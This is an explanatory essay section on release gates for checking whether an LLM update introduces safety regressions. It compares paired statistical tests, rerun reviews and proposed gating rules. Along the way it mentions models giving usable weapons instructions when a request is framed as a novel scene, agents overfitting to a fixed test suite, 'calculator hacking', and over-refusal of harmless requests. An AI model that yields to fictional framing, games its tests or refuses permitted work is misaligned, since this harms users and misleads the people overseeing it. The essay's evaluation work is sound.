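None of these rules requires a developer to check which prompts an update broke. Several researchers have proposed release gates that could require this check. A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a new version may ship. Depending on its design, a gate can compare two versions prompt by prompt and still approve an update that breaks many prompts.

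### SURE

Han and colleagues propose SURE, a procedure in which the reviewer runs both versions on a frozen safety suite, grades the answers under a judge policy declared beforehand, and applies an exact paired gate to the labels. The verdict is RELEASE, BLOCK or ESCALATE. The reviewer also gets a short audit card with the paired counts, the assumptions behind the judge policy, the gate's sensitivity, and checks of the judge against human labels.

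Han and colleagues do not specify in their abstract which hypothesis the gate tests, but the phrase "exact paired gate" suggests the exact version of McNemar's test. If the gate blocks an update only when newly unsafe prompts significantly outnumber newly safe ones, it can never block an update that lowers the attack success rate (ASR) under the same judge, however many prompts become unsafe. In the 1,000-prompt example, with 25 prompts newly unsafe and 65 newly safe, the p-value for harm would be above 0.999. To block that update, the gate would have to test something else, such as whether the share of newly unsafe prompts stays under a limit. A McNemar gate could still help where judges disagree, because the ASR may fall under the judge the developer used and rise under another.

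Han and colleagues tried the gate on 10 pairs of models with each of 12 judge policies, and it rejected in 56 of the 120 combinations. Other paired gates gave the same result as the exact one in 95 of 96 comparisons, though this is less reassuring if they all test the same hypothesis. The number of judges whose labels led to a block ranged from 0 of 12 for one pair of models to 11 of 12 for another. If these blocks are the 56 rejections, at least six of the ten pairs had between 1 and 11 blocks, so the verdict for most pairs depended on the choice of judge.

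Five people also labeled 300 cases in a blinded audit and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.823). The audit identified judge policies that were stable but uninformative. In the extreme case, a judge that calls nearly every answer safe would produce almost no discordant prompts, so the gate would never block anything.

The declared policy also has to match what the operator means by unsafe. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, describes an assistant in clinical research software that should answer only questions about configuration and documentation. Recommending a treatment could breach regulations even if the advice is correct. An operator can write this rule into the judge's instructions, but the judge may not follow it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found them generally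 unlikely to change their verdicts when the definition of safety differed from their default. The operator therefore needs human labels that apply its own rule.

The SURE abstract also leaves out the conditions for ESCALATE. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, has a comparable third verdict with an exact definition:

- FAIL if the new version's pass rate is significantly lower and the gap is at least a size chosen in advance.
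- PASS if the drop is not significant and the test had enough power, meaning a high enough chance of detecting a drop of that size.
- INCONCLUSIVE in all other cases.

Suppose a prompt draws no unsafe answers in 20 tries from the old version and three in 20 from the new one. The difference is not significant (p = 0.12, one-sided Fisher's test). But a test with 20 tries per version would detect a true rise from 0% to 15% only about 17% of the time, so the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE for a tester who wants to catch rises of that size. If the only verdicts were pass and fail, the prompt would pass because the test was too small.

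### A gate on broken tasks

*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) centers the release decision on newly failing cases. It describes an automated process for improving an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. The process rewrites the agent's instructions, code and tools but keeps the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the experiments). Each round produces one candidate and runs it on the same development tasks as the current version. The release check treats many newly failing tasks as a release accident and newly passing tasks as evidence of a fix. It also checks that the fixes fall mainly on the problems the candidate targeted. Zhang sets no universal thresholds.

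These are five of the 11 candidates from a test of tool use:

| Candidate | Tasks fixed | Tasks broken | Share of earlier passes broken | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | 0.6% | accepted |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | 4.0% | rejected |
| 7 | 9 | 15 | 2.1% | rejected |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.3% | accepted |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 0.4% | rejected |

Candidates 7 and 11 broke more tasks than they fixed, so a gate on the average would have rejected them too. Of the 11 candidates, the two approaches differ only on candidate 3. It fixed more tasks than any other candidate and would have raised the average, but Zhang's gate rejected it for the 28 it broke. Its net gain could have been due to chance (p = 0.12 on McNemar's test), so a developer who required a significant improvement would also have rejected it. In the 1,000-prompt example, the update breaks 2.8% of the prompts that the old version handled, which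 is four times the highest rate that Zhang's gate accepted.

Zhang also ran the process without the gate on a web browsing test. The total number of broken tasks across all releases rose from 18 to 95. Four releases counted as bad, meaning that they had more regressions than a preset threshold, compared with none with the gate. The agent's final score on held-out tasks was slightly higher without the gate, at 35.0% compared with 34.2%. The gate therefore prevented many regressions with little or no reduction in the average score. However, Zhang counted regressions on the same development tasks that the gate had used to filter candidates, so the gate was bound to do well on both measures. It remains unclear whether the gate also prevents regressions on unfamiliar tasks. None of these tasks tested how the agent handles harmful requests.

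### Gates for operators

An operator can test a new model version before switching to it, though it can't stop the provider from updating the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a testing procedure. The operator writes production contracts, which are measurable requirements for the model's behavior, and sorts its test prompts into categories by the risk to its product. A compatibility gate then holds the update for review if the new version misses a threshold in any category. For an assistant that writes code, the paper's example thresholds are a pass rate above 95% on database code plus some mandatory tests, 100% valid formatting, and no security violations.

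The gate compares the new version's category scores with these thresholds, not with the old version's answers. An update can therefore pass a 95% threshold while failing prompts that the old version handled. A threshold of zero violations prevents this because a single violation on any prompt stops the update.

The evidence for the procedure is thin. Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts and ran them by hand, three to five times each, on seven Claude models. Database and authentication code stayed stable across models, while responses to tasks that asked for structured data changed more. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test for safe encoding on the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent change in the service, but with so few runs it could be chance. They set their thresholds by intuition, and they list how to calibrate them and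 how many runs are needed as open problems.

*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tests a similar gate on a system that handles support tickets, comparing the original with four versions whose instructions were deliberately damaged. The gate rejected all four. One version raised the rate of successful workflows by 3 percentage points but cut compliance with policy by 8. Another version's scores fell by only one to three points, which is about one or two tickets out of 60. Because all four changes were harmful by design, the results can't show how often the gate would reject a harmless change on differences that small.

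### Reviewing the 1,000-prompt example

A review of the example would start with the first run, in which 25 prompts became unsafe and 65 became safe. The original counts and the results below are invented.

The reviewer first runs each of the 90 discordant prompts 20 more times on each version, which produces 3,600 answers. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the same batch setting that the service will use. Reruns are useful because the direction of a comparison can change between evaluations. Latif and colleagues twice evaluated the same saved checkpoints on 200 requests, with one answer per request. A checkpoint trained by reinforcement learning had an unsafe rate 3 points higher than the baseline in one evaluation and 5.5 points lower in the other. When they regraded saved answers from the second evaluation five times, the judge gave the same grade every time in 98.7% of cases,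 so random grading is unlikely to explain much of the reversal.

Suppose the reruns divide the 25 newly unsafe prompts into three groups. On 14, the new version fails at least five times in 20 and the old version never does. On six, both versions fail about equally often, so the old version's safe answer in the first run was luck. On the other five, the new version fails between one and four times and the old version never does, which is too few failures to tell whether the new version is worse. The reruns confirm the improvement on 50 of the 65 newly safe prompts. The reviewer also reruns 100 of the 855 prompts that both versions seemed to handle and finds no regression.

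A second judge and two people then read the flagged answers to the 19 prompts still in question. The people make the final decision, because two judges can make the same mistake. They find that on seven prompts the model refused but repeated the harmful request in its refusal, which misled the first judge. This leaves 12 confirmed regressions, ten frequent and two rare, or about half of the original 25.

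The reviewer also needs a rule for answers that have no label. Latif and colleagues report that their script for repeated grading recorded an answer as safe if the call to the judge failed, which could make a model look safer than it was. The release gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a study of a small model that trains on tasks it writes itself, instead counts any unmeasured check as failed.

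Next, the reviewer sorts the 12 regressions by severity. Four of the answers, all about weapons, contain usable instructions. The other eight are vague or incomplete, and of these, two are about weapons, five about self-harm and one about fraud.

All four severe prompts present the request as a scene in a novel, so they probably expose a single weakness. For this reason, the paired test in *The Frontier Must Grow* counts a family of related items only once. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing regression tests, builds on an argument by Ma and colleagues that testers should track groups of related prompts, because a language model's answer to a single prompt varies too much and an overall score is too coarse.

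To find out how far the weakness extends, the reviewer writes 30 new requests about weapons, each set in fiction, and has someone check that each request is still harmful. Suppose the new version fails on 12 of the 30 and the old version on one. Even if the two versions failed on entirely different requests, a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003). The update has weakened the model's handling of a whole type of request, and the suite contained four examples of it.

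### Three rules and three verdicts

The decision depends on the rule. The table applies three possible rules to the first run and then to the results of the review.

| Rule | First run | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Block if newly unsafe prompts significantly outnumber newly safe ones | release | release |
| Block unless the 95% upper bound on the share of newly unsafe prompts is below 3% | block | block until more reruns |
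| Escalate if any weapons prompt is newly unsafe; block if people confirm usable instructions | escalate | block |

Under the first rule, the update ships because 65 is more than 25 and 50 is more than 12. Under the third rule, the update goes to human reviewers because 12 of the newly unsafe prompts in the first run concern weapons, and the four severe answers then determine the decision.

The second rule's 3% limit should cover regressions that the first run missed as well as the 12 confirmed ones. The confirmed regressions alone give an upper bound of 1.9%, which would pass the update, but the review only removed false alarms from the list of 25 and did not add missed regressions. Finding none among 100 of the 855 apparently unchanged prompts is still consistent with a rate of about 3%, or roughly 25 more regressions. With the 12 already confirmed, the total could be 37, or 3.7% of the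 suite, which is above the limit. If the reviewer reran 300 of the 855 and again found none, the possible total would fall to about 21, and the update would pass.

A developer who picked the rule after seeing the counts could get whichever verdict it wanted. Song's (2026) method for maintaining AI agents in companies, *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, therefore forbids any automated system that improves an agent from changing the criteria its changes must meet.

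After a block, the developer could still release the new version and route requests about weapons to the old one, much as Anthropic has an older model answer some questions sent to Fable 5. The reviewer would then have to test the combined system, because the router will miss some disguised requests.

### The case against such gates

A critic could reply that blocking the update harms people, because while the developer investigates 12 prompts, the old version stays in service and fails on 40 more prompts in every 1,000 than its replacement would. On this view, developers should judge an update by its expected harm, meaning how often people send each kind of request multiplied by the damage an unsafe answer does. People harmed by the old version's failures count as much as those who relied on its safe answers. Developers can estimate part of this harm directly by replaying real conversations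 with the new model, as Williams and colleagues did.

The critic is right that delaying an update can do harm, and a gate that doesn't count fixes can make users less safe. But this is no reason to prefer the ordinary ASR, which gives every prompt the same weight. To estimate the change in expected harm, a developer needs to know which prompts regressed and how bad the new answers are, and the paired review provides this information. With 50 confirmed fixes and 12 confirmed regressions, and equal use of every prompt, the update does more harm than good if the average regression is more than about 4.2 times as harmful as the average failure it fixed. Four answers with usable weapons instructions could raise the average above that threshold if most of the fixes concern minor fraud. Replayed conversations would probably not settle the question, because they rarely include requests this unusual.

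A ban on any regression is much harder to defend, because noise alone would block most updates. All 11 of Zhang's candidates broke at least two tasks, so the ban would have rejected every one and left the agent at its starting score of 54.0% on the tool-use test instead of 73.5%.

Song nevertheless requires the agent to pass every safety case in each of three to five runs. In an invented example, an agent that approves product reviews gets new instructions, and its score rises from 91.0% to 93.5% (95.5% by the example's own counts). But the agent publishes personal data in 3 of 20 privacy cases, so the gate blocks the change. Such a rule becomes harder to meet as the number of cases grows. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unsafe answer on each run, it has about a 90% chance of passing 20 prompts five times each, but less than a 1% chance of passing 1,000 prompts five times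 each. The old version would fail that test too. A developer can therefore demand perfection on a short list of critical prompts, but needs a failure limit above zero for the rest of the suite.

A fixed suite also encourages developers to train to the test. Zhang's final web-browsing agent scored 78.5% on the development tasks that the gate used, but 34.2% on held-out tasks. Similarly, in *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening*, the ASR fell to safe levels within three rounds of attack and retraining, but models trained against a single attack method remained vulnerable to others. Even a secret suite becomes less reliable if a developer submits one candidate after another. If each bad candidate has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%.

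Song's answer is to restrict access to part of the suite. Once someone inspects a hidden case to debug a change, the case moves to the open part and a new one replaces it. A tester can also use new prompts for each update, because a paired comparison requires only that both versions answer the same prompts. Some of these can come from recent conversations. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking, which was then new, before GPT-5.1's release. A developer with new prompts and continued access to the old version can answer most of this objection, but it remains a serious problem for public suites and for outsiders who lose access when a provider retires a model.

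The remaining objection is that these reviews are expensive. Asking both versions all 1,000 prompts 20 times takes 40,000 answers, while rerunning only the 90 discordant prompts and 300 of the others takes 15,600. Song saves more by running only 5% to 15% of the cases after each small change, always including every safety case, and the full set before a release. Testers can't save much by predicting which prompts will break, since Sheng and Lu found no dependable warning sign on capability tests. Staff time may cost more than computing, because people have to read the flagged answers and check that the new variants are still harmful. A large developer can afford this for every release, but many operators can't, and the most they can practically do may be to run a short list of critical prompts several times on both versions.

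A model that refused everything would satisfy nearly all of these rules, including the three in the table, if they counted only unsafe answers. The reviewer therefore also has to count the harmless prompts that only the new version declines. Song sets a limit on what the method calls avoidable abstention, in which an agent declines or hands over a task that it had the evidence and authority to complete.

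Adding this check can leave a developer with nothing to release. *The Three-Axis Audit Problem* varied the share of harmless examples in safety training and checked the resulting models for direct safety, refusals of harmless requests, and resistance to unfamiliar attacks. No share tested produced a model that passed all three checks. Models that were not robust passed two of the three possible pairs of checks. A developer in that position has to decide before testing how many new refusals of harmless requests it will accept in return for fewer unsafe answers, and no paired test can determine that number.
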